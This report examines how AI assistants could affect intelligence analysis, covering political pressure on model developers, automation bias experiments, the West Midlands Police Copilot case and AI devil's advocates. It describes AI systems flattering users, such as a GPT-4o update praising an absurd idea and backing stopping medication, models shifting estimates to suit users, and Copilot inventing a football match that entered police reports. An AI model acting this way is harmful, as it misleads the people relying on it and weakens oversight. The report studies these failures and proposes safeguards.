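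Developers have already changed a model's behaviour for everyone by accident. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that after a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, users reported that the model praised an absurd business idea and supported a decision to stop taking medication. Users noticed because the answers were ridiculous, but a slight bias on one foreign policy question would be much harder to spot.

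The US government has argued that a developer's control over its model is dangerous. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Olson (2026) writes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that the Pentagon would need months to remove Claude from its systems.

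On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

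The dispute was about how the military may use Claude, so it doesn't show that anyone has slanted an assessment through a model. But the majority's reasoning applies to every company that supplies the agencies, since each can influence its own models. The government can influence those models too, because a company that has seen a competitor lose federal business may try harder to please the government. The dispute also had a clear political element: CleanTechnica's *AI — Used In Deciding To Attack Iran, Productivity Paradox, Suicide Instigator* (2026) quotes Trump calling Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company".

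An agency could reduce the risk of political pressure altering an assistant's answers by running a fixed set of test questions before every change to its model or instructions. Some of the correct answers should embarrass the current administration, and others should embarrass its opponents. If the answers differed from earlier ones, congressional overseers could ask who had changed the model or instructions and why.

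### AI and the decision to attack Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war has gone much worse than Trump expected. Some commentators have wondered whether sycophantic AI helped cause it. The AI critic Gary Marcus raised the idea in what he called a "hot take". His piece *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* starts from an unnamed diplomat's remark that the United States had presumably used AI for its strategy. Marcus argues that generative AI lacks a robust model of the world, copes badly with new situations and tells users that their ideas are wonderful. He finds it "not altogether difficult to imagine" Pentagon leaders succumbing to the flattery.

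Marcus offers no evidence that any of them did. CleanTechnica mentioned AI's use in the decision in a headline, but wrote "We don't know" about whether AI helped or hurt. A reader of the Marcus post replied that just before the war, DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had put the odds of successful regime change at "basically zero". Nobody can check that recollection, but it illustrates how a chatbot can give an unwelcome answer to a neutral question.

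Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* reports that the agencies warned of the risks of war with Iran, including the danger to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and that President Trump chose war anyway. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had told him that Iran's forces would collapse quickly and that the government might follow. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, reportedly called the regime-change scenario "farcical". The article calls the outcome "permission capture", in which a leader passes over sound intelligence in favour of whoever makes action seem easy. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* adds that weeks before the attack the CIA thought hardliners might replace Iran's supreme leader if he died. It also says that the easy capture of Venezuela's president in January had made Trump overconfident.

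Both accounts rely heavily on leaks, and officials who want to avoid blame have a strong reason to leak that they gave a warning. Curlee attributes the war partly to politicization, since the administration had fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over an assessment that contradicted the president. She writes of crises that "no one was willing to forecast", but the reported warnings contradict that. If the reports are accurate, the Iran war resulted mainly from a leader's decision to disregard sound intelligence, which this report does not define as an intelligence failure.

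There is good evidence that the military used AI to fight the Iran war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform, helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day. Olson cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, choosing targets and simulating battles. The Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn statement that Grok had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and that it could support military planning and analysis of enemy positions. Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, notes that the government used the statement in court to defend a data centre belonging to Grok's maker, so the AI chief had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

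These reports describe a military carrying out a war, and none shows the president or his advisers asking a model whether to start one. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relays a CNN report of a serious chatbot error about a Chinese ship's cargo, but the error came after the war had begun. An overoptimistic model could still have done harm, because simulating battles and assessing intelligence are close to strategy.

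AI might still have encouraged overconfidence without flattering anyone. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A system that produces a thousand targets in a day makes a campaign look decisive whether or not the enemy is about to give up. This explanation is also conjecture, but it fits the military's known uses of AI better than Marcus's does.

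### No career to protect and a record to check

Assistants have one advantage over analysts under political pressure, since an official such as Gabbard cannot fire an assistant for disloyalty. An analyst who wanted to retract Curveball's claims in 2003 risked being forced out, whereas an assistant would have drafted the retraction for anyone who asked. The draft might have helped, but a manager would still have had to publish it.

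Fear for one's career is only one reason to give way to pressure. The models Allen and Peterson tested had no jobs or reputations to lose, but many still changed their estimates to suit the user. Their makers do have something to lose, as Anthropic discovered. An assistant is also unlikely to complain. Kent's emails became public because they circulated among intelligence officers, some of whom were alarmed by them. If he had sent the same instructions to an assistant, it might have rewritten the memo without anyone else finding out.

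The better argument for assistants is that their work leaves a record. The WMD Commission could only ask analysts whether pressure had swayed them and decide whether to believe the answer, because it could not rerun their 2002 work without the pressure. With an assistant, an ombuds could take an analyst's saved request, delete the sentence that reveals the wanted conclusion, and run both versions 30 times. If the answers differed, the ombuds would have direct evidence of skewing, even if the analyst had never noticed it.

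The test requires the agency to keep the request, the files and the exact version of the model. It can't detect bias in the standing instructions unless the ombuds can change those too, because the bias would affect both sides of the comparison equally. A conversation in a corridor or an official's chat on a private phone leaves no record.

Who controls the record also matters. The intelligence agencies' ombuds works inside Gabbard's old office. Curlee compares this arrangement to a complaint box held by the person complained about. The papers the White House released in July 2026 included a CIA note on China with no date, serial number or named office, so officials can evidently skip ordinary record-keeping when they choose.

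The same logs could be used against analysts. The administration has revoked the security clearances of dozens of current and former officials, some of them over past work. An analyst who asks an assistant for the best case against the president's view of Venezuela is doing the job properly, but a hostile director could treat the log of that request as evidence of disloyalty. Analysts who fear this will avoid raising their doubts with the assistant, so an ombuds who searches the logs will find only safe questions.

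## Whether analysts catch an assistant's errors

An assistant's mistake reaches a policymaker only if both the analyst who requested the draft and everyone who reviews it miss the mistake. When officials promise that people will stay in charge, they imply that people will notice the assistant's errors. Experiments give some reason to doubt this. In 2025, a British police force also failed to correct a reference to an invented football match during nearly seven weeks of planning.

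### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to errors in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an organisation that used the automated settings by default.

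People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. An agency that only tells its analysts to trust assistants less may reduce errors like those in the Patriot accidents but increase errors like the *Vincennes* crew's.

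Automation bias can make people act on a machine's bad advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An analyst makes an error of commission by repeating a false sentence from an assistant's summary, and an error of omission by missing a report that the assistant left out. The omission is harder to catch because there is nothing in the summary to check.

People rely on machines more when tasks are hard, deadlines are short, or they doubt their own ability. Horowitz and Kahn cite research by Chong and colleagues in which people often blamed themselves for a bad result and kept relying on an AI that performed poorly. But a visible failure can make people distrust a normally reliable system.

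Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 200 of an assistant's cited sentences is wrong and an analyst checks 15 a day. The analyst will find an error about every 13 working days on average, and might well give up checking before finding the first. As assistants improve and make fewer errors, people may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

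### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile from features such as its tail. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was right and whether they described it as extensively tested or still in training.

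People changed their answers 23% of the time, and more often in the harder rounds. When the advice came from AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those who knew a little and 16% for those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make analysts trust AI more, at least for a while.

These figures measure how often people switched, whether or not the advice was good. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got only 53% right on a question with two possible answers. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to defer to a teammate with "extensive testing and training", so some of this switching was sensible.

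In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds and the comparison group in 23%. The figures in the paper's text are 6.5% and 11.6%. By either set of figures, the cadets switched about 60% as often as the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and cautiously suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference.

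A simpler explanation is that the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the comparison group. In the original survey, each extra correct practice answer went with only about one percentage point less switching to AI advice, which would explain little of the gap. But most of the variation in those scores was luck, since five coin tosses would vary almost as much, so the survey probably understates how much skill reduces switching. The groups also differed in nationality, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

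The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the teammate as well tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in training. Whether the teammate was human or AI made almost no difference. The comparison group treated tested and untested teammates alike. Giving more weight to a tested teammate is a good habit in real life, but it didn't help the cadets here because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Analysts could make the same mistake with an assistant that their agency approved after testing it on questions unlike theirs.

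The advice in these experiments was a one-word verdict, while an assistant gives a page of reasons, and people tend to trust longer answers more. The participants had also committed to an answer before they heard the advice. An analyst who asks for a first draft usually hasn't committed to one, so the experiments may well understate how much analysts would rely on an assistant.

Agencies could copy that part of the design by having analysts write down a provisional judgment before they open the assistant. Analysts should not share that judgment with the assistant, because assistants tend to agree with views the user has stated. This practice fits research by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the most effective safeguards make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

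### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant for a one-page summary of 200 reports. Reading them all at three minutes each would take ten hours. The summary has 15 citations, and checking each against its source takes two minutes, so half an hour is enough to catch any claim the assistant invented or misread.

The analyst learns nothing in that half hour about what the assistant left out. To look for omissions, the analyst could spend another hour reading 20 of the 200 reports, chosen at random. If the assistant ignored something important in 20 of the 200, the sample will include at least one of those about nine times in ten. If it ignored a single crucial report, the sample has only a one in ten chance of including it. To be sure, the analyst would have to read all 200, and the assistant would then have saved no time.

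How long a sentence takes to check depends on what it claims. "The source reported a new building in March" takes two minutes to verify. "No reporting suggests that the site has closed" could take ten hours, because the analyst has to read all the files, and an analyst with a deadline that afternoon will accept it or delete it without checking. Agencies could reasonably let assistants write sentences like the first one freely, but require someone who has read the files to vouch for any claim that evidence is absent.

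### Influence before the draft exists

Even a reviewer with unlimited time can only check what is in the draft. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal in June 2026 that an assistant's influence starts earlier, because it affects how analysts frame a problem and which approaches they consider, much as a colleague does in conversation. Pfaff says this can happen again at every later stage, and bases the argument on Edwin Hutchins's view that thinking is spread across people, tools and surroundings.

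If an analyst in 2002 had been able to ask an assistant to outline a paper on Iraq's chemical weapons, the assistant could have proposed sections on the agents, the production sites, the size of the stockpile and the means of delivery. Reviewers could have confirmed every sentence in the paper without noticing that it had no section on whether Iraq still had chemical weapons. Analysts in 2002 neglected that question without an assistant, but a colleague could have asked them why.

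Pfaff's article offers an argument but no measurements. She also argues that AI cannot think, and mentions that a language model, if asked, will answer that it can't generate new knowledge. A model's description of itself is poor evidence, and models have settled open conjectures in mathematics. But her point about framing doesn't depend on whether AI can think. If anything, an analyst is more likely to adopt an outline from a more capable assistant.

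She makes five recommendations:

- separate AI contributions from human ones in the finished product, and describe the prompts
- reinforce the use of dissent, devil's advocates, alternative analysis and structured analytic techniques
- combine several models with human judgment, so that the tools don't all push analysts toward the same answer
- train analysts to recognise invented facts, bias and overconfidence
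- keep audit logs, add validation steps, and review cases where a judgment derived from AI proved wrong

Using several models will help less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Describing the prompts comes closest to addressing her main concern, provided that analysts include the early ones. An analyst who asked a model for an outline and then wrote the whole paper alone may believe that AI contributed nothing.

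Martin, writing in the same journal in September 2026, starts from the idea that policymakers delegate intelligence work to analysts, so an analyst who gives part of it to an assistant is delegating it again. Delegation is the more familiar way to think about assistants, but managers who delegate normally decide what the question is and know enough to judge the answer. If Pfaff is right, an assistant weakens the analyst's control over the question. And if the analyst hasn't read the reports, they may have to look up the answer when a policymaker asks "How do you know?"

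### How new analysts learn to spot errors

Pfaff also worries that new analysts will get less of the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches them to understand a problem and develop judgment. She offers no data, but the concern is plausible, especially if the cadets resisted bad advice because they were good at the task. An analyst who has never had to work out from raw reports whether two sources are the same man is less likely to notice when a summary counts him as two sources.

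An agency might not notice this loss of skill for years. Its experienced reviewers learned the work without assistants and would keep catching errors until they retired. By then, the people replacing them might have spent their whole careers editing assistants' drafts.

On the other hand, an assistant will answer a beginner's questions at any hour, and writing a twentieth routine summary probably teaches an analyst very little. An agency could test how assistants affect new analysts' ability to catch errors by choosing half of them at random to work without one for their first year. It could then give both groups old cases with errors planted in them and see which group finds more.

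### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, with no tickets for the Israeli club's fans. The city's safety advisory group, which advises the council on public events, had decided on 16 October to ban them, mainly because West Midlands Police recommended it. The prime minister called it the wrong decision, and both the police inspectorate and a committee of MPs investigated.

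They found that the force had used Microsoft Copilot, a commercial assistant. Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, described in a letter to the MPs how one of its errors reached the advisory group. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the United Kingdom. The manager emailed the results that day to the silver commander, who was responsible for the tactical plan and noted them in it. On 17 September the manager also presented them at the first meeting of the gold group, which set the strategy. The false match then appeared in a report dated 23 October, which the force gave the advisory group for its meeting the next day.

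That report gave Maccabi Tel Aviv's last British match as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. Anyone could have checked this in a minute, because football results are public. The force's football officer had run a separate Google search on the subject, but the error remained.

Guildford told the MPs on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping", not from AI. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. He learned about Copilot three days later and wrote to apologise. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he didn't mislead MPs intentionally but showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since others in the force already knew. The committee also saw evidence suggesting that Copilot was used without authorisation.

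The chief inspector of constabulary listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, including the match. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) compares them with what Dutch police and official Dutch reports said about disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi Tel Aviv played Ajax there. These are six of the eight.

| What the police report claimed | What the inspectorate found |
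|---|---|
| Maccabi Tel Aviv played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They said they deployed 1,200 |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| Fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
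| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was a single report of an assault on one driver |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

### What Copilot caused and what the force already believed

The invented match almost certainly didn't cause the ban. It was already in the force's plan in early September, when the force still expected to admit the visiting fans. The written report containing it reached the advisory group eight days after the decision. The report could still have mattered, because the group's chair wanted to use it to consider the ban afresh at a later meeting. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), says the report "underpinned the decision", which doesn't fit these dates unless the IOPC means the later meeting.

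Copilot may have done more harm through its other answers. The Home Affairs Committee found that the force's "tipping point" was its assessment of the events in Amsterdam. The committee also saw confidential evidence that some key claims about those events came from a Copilot query. Some of this material was in a letter that the gold commander sent the advisory group on 10 October, six days before the ban. In its own letter, written a month before the committee agreed its report, the inspectorate attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot.

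The officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. But Cooke points out that the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they decided what to recommend.

People also made errors that didn't involve the assistant. Guildford later admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The Dutch police recalled mentioning 5,000 officers to the force, but in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. Only one West Midlands officer attended the online meeting with them. He turned his handwritten notes into an email and threw the notes away, and nobody recorded the meeting, so inspectors couldn't establish what the Dutch police had said.

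Cooke concluded that confirmation bias influenced both the recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it. The inspectorate defines this bias as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). The errors support Cooke's conclusion, because all except the one about the West Ham match made the fans or the disorder look worse. The force also apparently didn't ask police in other countries where the team had played more recently. It consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban, although Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part.

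The match also carried real risks. The force had reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" before it, and the Dutch police confirmed saying that they never wanted Maccabi Tel Aviv to play in Amsterdam again. The force might well have recommended the ban without Copilot. Most plausibly, it had already formed a view of the fans, Copilot supplied some false material that fitted that view, and nobody checked the material because it fitted.

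A loaded question about Amsterdam could have made this worse. The committee doesn't give the wording of the query, so readers can't tell whether the assistant introduced the slant or repeated the user's own.

The usual review might not have caught the false West Ham match either. Cooke criticised the force because some of the report's material had bypassed its intelligence structure, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had no part in preparing it. But the false match came from the intelligence manager, and colleagues who received it from that office had good reason to assume someone had checked it.

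The IOPC announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

### Why similar cases could stay secret

The truth about Birmingham emerged because people outside the force could check its claims. Someone leaked the written report to the press. The *Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about it, who did not recognise parts of the account. MPs questioned the chief constable in public twice, and the inspectorate interviewed the people who had done the research.

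A false claim in a classified assessment would face much less of this scrutiny. Few people would see it, and those who did could go to prison for showing it to a journalist. A claim about a foreign weapons programme can't be checked against a public list of results, and the foreign government won't correct the record. Even a determined overseer might get a sincere but false answer, as the MPs did on 6 January, because the head of an agency may not know which tools the staff used. The lack of a known case from an intelligence agency is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

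Ordinary policing may soon provide more examples. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) describes an investigation of a senior Derbyshire officer, though the claims are again only allegations.

### Declarations, logs and planted errors

The inspectorate's final report on the affair recommends that police chiefs set up robust quality checks for intelligence products made with AI. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) adds that members of safety advisory groups should declare any use of AI tools and have a person verify the output. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

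A ban is unlikely to be enough. If staff were already using Copilot without authorisation, another ban would give them one more reason to keep quiet about it. A general declaration that a report "used AI" becomes useless once every report carries it. A label on the sentence itself, such as "from Copilot, not checked", would have helped far more in this case, provided it stayed with the sentence through the email, the plan, the briefing and the report.

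Logs don't depend on anyone's honesty if staff use the agency's own tools. In the West Midlands case, a saved record of the query and the answer would have shown within minutes where the match came from. It would also have shown whether the wording about Amsterdam was loaded and which claims the force itself added.

Axon's Draft One writes police reports from body-camera footage. In *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, Laperruque (2026) complains that its design avoids tracking which parts officers edit, so nobody can audit how often it makes mistakes. An intelligence agency should refuse to buy a drafting tool with that limitation, because the difference between the assistant's draft and the analyst's final version is the most direct evidence of which errors the analyst caught.

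If analysts change 2% of an assistant's sentences, the assistant may be excellent or the analysts may not be reading carefully. To tell which, an agency could plant errors in practice drafts and count how many the analysts find. If they find 30 out of 50, the true detection rate is probably between 46% and 74%, a wide range but better than a guess. The test should also include some true statements that look wrong. Otherwise, analysts could score perfectly by deleting everything that surprised them. In 2002, doing so would have removed the correct statement that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for rockets.

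## Using an assistant to argue against a judgment

An assistant that drafts an assessment can introduce errors, while one that only criticises someone else's draft does harm mainly if people act on bad criticism or stop criticising drafts themselves because the assistant does it.

The case for using assistants this way is strong. Before the Iraq war, government files already held evidence against the centrifuge theory and one of the sources on mobile laboratories, but it didn't reach the right people or didn't persuade them. An assistant with access to the files could use such evidence to raise objections to every draft within minutes. It doesn't risk a promotion by disagreeing, and an analyst can ask it for the opposite view without annoying a colleague. Its judgment is also no longer obviously worse than a person's, since the Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably caught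 up with exceptional human forecasters. Even an assistant whose objections are usually wrong could be worth using if reading them takes ten minutes.

### How people have been made to disagree

Agencies have long tried to get the same benefit from people. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not he believes the argument. A red team plays the adversary. In a key assumptions check, analysts list what must be true for a judgment to hold and ask how sure they are of each item. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer designed, they compare rival explanations with the evidence in a table and look for evidence against each one. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that analysts need such structured analytic techniques because errors like clinging to a first estimate are predictable.

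The US government's 2009 tradecraft primer and a 2013 British defence handbook both include ACH. Dhami (2019) finds its popularity surprising, given how few people had tested it. Test results have been discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH with others from the same cohort who had not. When asked to assign probabilities to hypotheses, the ACH group gave less coherent and marginally less accurate answers. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) cites an experiment by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

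Other results are more favorable to structured techniques. A systematic review that sampled more than 2,000 studies found moderate to strong support for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, and concluded that weighing evidence matters more than looking for disconfirming evidence. In an online experiment, a flexible technique produced better reasoning than a fixed sequence of steps or no technique. So structure can help, but agencies adopted ACH without good evidence that it makes analysts more accurate.

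A different problem with appointing a dissenter is that everyone knows the dissent is assigned, so colleagues can listen politely without changing anything. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) summarises research finding that designated advocates often don't hold the view they argue, risk being shunned if they challenge powerful colleagues, and can't speak for people who have kept their doubts to themselves.

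### The tubes in a table

The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes shows how ACH works. Here are the two main hypotheses and four items of evidence.

| Evidence | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets | Which hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq said they were for rockets | Expected, as a cover story | Expected | Neither |
| They could work in a centrifuge | Expected | Quite possible, since the alloy is strong | Centrifuges, slightly |
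| They exactly matched tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996 | An odd coincidence | Expected | Rockets, strongly |
| Iraq's specifications were stricter than a simple rocket seemed to need | Expected | Surprising | Centrifuges, somewhat |

The top two rows are the most useful part of the table. Analysts at the CIA put a lot of weight on the fact that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but that was nearly as likely if the tubes were for rockets. The bottom two rows distinguish better between the hypotheses, but they support opposite ones. An analyst who only counts the items that conflict with each hypothesis will find a tie.

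To break the draw, the analyst has to weight the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exact match is 20 times as likely if the tubes are for rockets. The strict specifications are 3 times as likely if the tubes are for centrifuges, and their suitability for a centrifuge is 1.5 times as likely. Iraq's statement is equally likely either way. The combined evidence favours rockets by 20 / (3 × 1.5), or about 4.4 to 1. An analyst who started out undecided should end up about 82% sure of rockets, and one who started out 80% sure of centrifuges should end up only 53% sure of rockets. Dhami points out that ACH can depart from Bayes's rule when the hypotheses were far from equally likely at the start. In 2002, most analysts started out believing that one hypothesis was much more likely than the other.

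Leaving out the third row reverses the answer and makes the undecided analyst about 82% sure of centrifuges. The two main rocket analysts at the Army's intelligence center didn't know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, so their table would have lacked that row, and ACH would have led them to a well-documented but wrong answer.

### What an assistant could add to the table, and where it could fail

An assistant could help by proposing hypotheses that are missing from the table. For example, Iraq might have wanted the tubes for rockets while planning to use the spares in centrifuges. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested this ability on 988 cases drawn from scientific papers, company filings, accident investigations and similar documents. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to suggest explanations or ideas worth investigating. Another model compared the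 suggestions in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts.

Hypotheses from three of the models scored higher overall than those extracted from the original documents. Only one model's hypotheses did so in accident investigations, which are probably the closest of the six fields to intelligence. The scores reflect how well grounded and useful the hypotheses looked, so a false hypothesis could still score well.

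Zhong and colleagues also let the models use 12 structured techniques adapted from an intelligence handbook, including ACH. The 15 models' ratings spanned about 360 points. With the techniques, one model gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best without them, lost nearly 60. The techniques did harm partly by narrowing the list of hypotheses too far. Training analysts in ACH didn't improve their analysis, and an agency shouldn't assume that telling a model to "use ACH" will improve the model's.

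Finding evidence is a better use of the assistant, since a search could have found the rocket's dimensions for the Army's analysts. The assistant should then show the source document and let the analyst judge it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that human raters became more accurate when they were shown an AI's search results and selected evidence, while most of the other kinds of AI help tested made no improvement.

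Having an assistant fill in the cells is riskier. If the prompt reveals which hypothesis the office prefers, a sycophantic assistant could rate the tubes' exact match with the declared rockets as "consistent with a cover story" and so treat the strongest evidence against centrifuges as neutral. The analyst could ask for each cell in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the office's view, but what the model learned about Iraq in training might still affect its ratings. Once somebody has chosen the weights, software can reliably work out which row matters most. For the tubes, that row would have been the match with the rockets.

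### Forecasting with an assistant's help

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these forecasting experiments in November 2023 and reported it in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. They asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea that December. Some could consult GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

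Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the bad one. This is odd, because the bad assistant's own forecast of the migrant figure was almost six times the true number. One question, about Bitcoin, partly explains the result. Without it, the good assistant cut error by 41% and the bad one by 29%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment can't show why the bad assistant still helped. People who had no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day may have benefited from almost any number of roughly the right size. An analyst who has followed one country for ten years would gain much less from such a number.

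A person using a model is also not necessarily more accurate than the model alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions alone, consulted GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%.

A more recent pilot suggests that how people use the model matters a great deal. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had small teams discuss betting-market questions that would be settled between November 2025 and January 2026. Each person then gave a probability. Some teams had a language model, and Ming later sorted their members by how they had used it. The error is the Brier score multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time would score 25.

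| How people used the model | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| They had no model | 35 | 14.7 |
| They adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| They used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| They reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

The four models alone averaged 5.5, and the market's prices scored 3.5. Ming writes that the nine people who reasoned with the model matched or beat the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's.

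The people who used the model to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% to everything. That is alarming, because many offices will tell their analysts to "have the AI check it". According to Ming, these people used the model to support their own reasoning rather than challenge it, which is how one would expect sycophancy to do damage. But there were only nine of them, and Ming didn't assign people to different ways of using the model. The people who reasoned well with the model also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they may have been better forecasters to begin with.

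Ming also gave 30 other people a small model that replied with questions instead of answers. The share who reasoned back and forth rose from 21% to 30%, and those people did nearly as well as their counterparts in the main study (4.2). Users rated their satisfaction with the model at about 1 or 2 out of 10, so an agency that chose its tools by analysts' ratings would probably not buy it.

Models can also criticise one another's forecasts before an analyst sees them. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that this improved accuracy when three different models reviewed each other's work, but not when copies of one model did. If an assistant wrote the draft, the critic should therefore be a different model.

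### A machine as devil's advocate

The best evidence that an assistant can improve a group's decision comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 414 people in groups of three used a text chat to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone in a group had some of the same facts, but each person also had facts the others lacked, and nobody could reliably find the best candidate without pooling them.

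GPT-5 followed the chat in two thirds of the groups. It could summarise the discussion, prompt someone who had gone quiet or, if the group was agreeing too fast, argue for another candidate. Its only information about the candidates' ratings was what people typed. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of the groups without the model and 56.5% of the groups with it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

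This is a large improvement, but devil's advocacy may not have caused it, because the researchers didn't test it separately from the summaries and prompts. The measure of success also required a unanimous vote, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain may have come from persuading a last holdout to join two people who were already right. In intelligence the holdout is sometimes the one who is right, as the Department of Energy was about Iraq's aluminum tubes.

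The task also left out what made Iraq so hard, which was that nearly everybody in 2002 began with the same wrong belief. In the task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the groups began in disagreement and had to resolve it. Córdova and colleagues suggest trying a version in which all the members start by favouring the same wrong candidate, and that would be a much better test for intelligence agencies.

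Their participants were also strangers of equal rank. Lee and colleagues studied rank directly, with 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors decided whether the junior received a bonus, and the instructions gave the junior a different preference from theirs. In one version, an AI questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. Juniors rated their satisfaction with the process at 4.92 out of 7 with the AI, compared with 3.79 without it. One said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing.

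In another version, the junior could also send the AI a private objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. Juniors felt less safe in this version, although it should have protected them, and their ratings fell from 4.25 to 3.17. They watched the seniors dismiss their arguments. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior explained. Across the experiment, final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also describes the effect of an AI devil's advocate on decisions as subtle, and one junior in that study thought it wasn't worth the effort.

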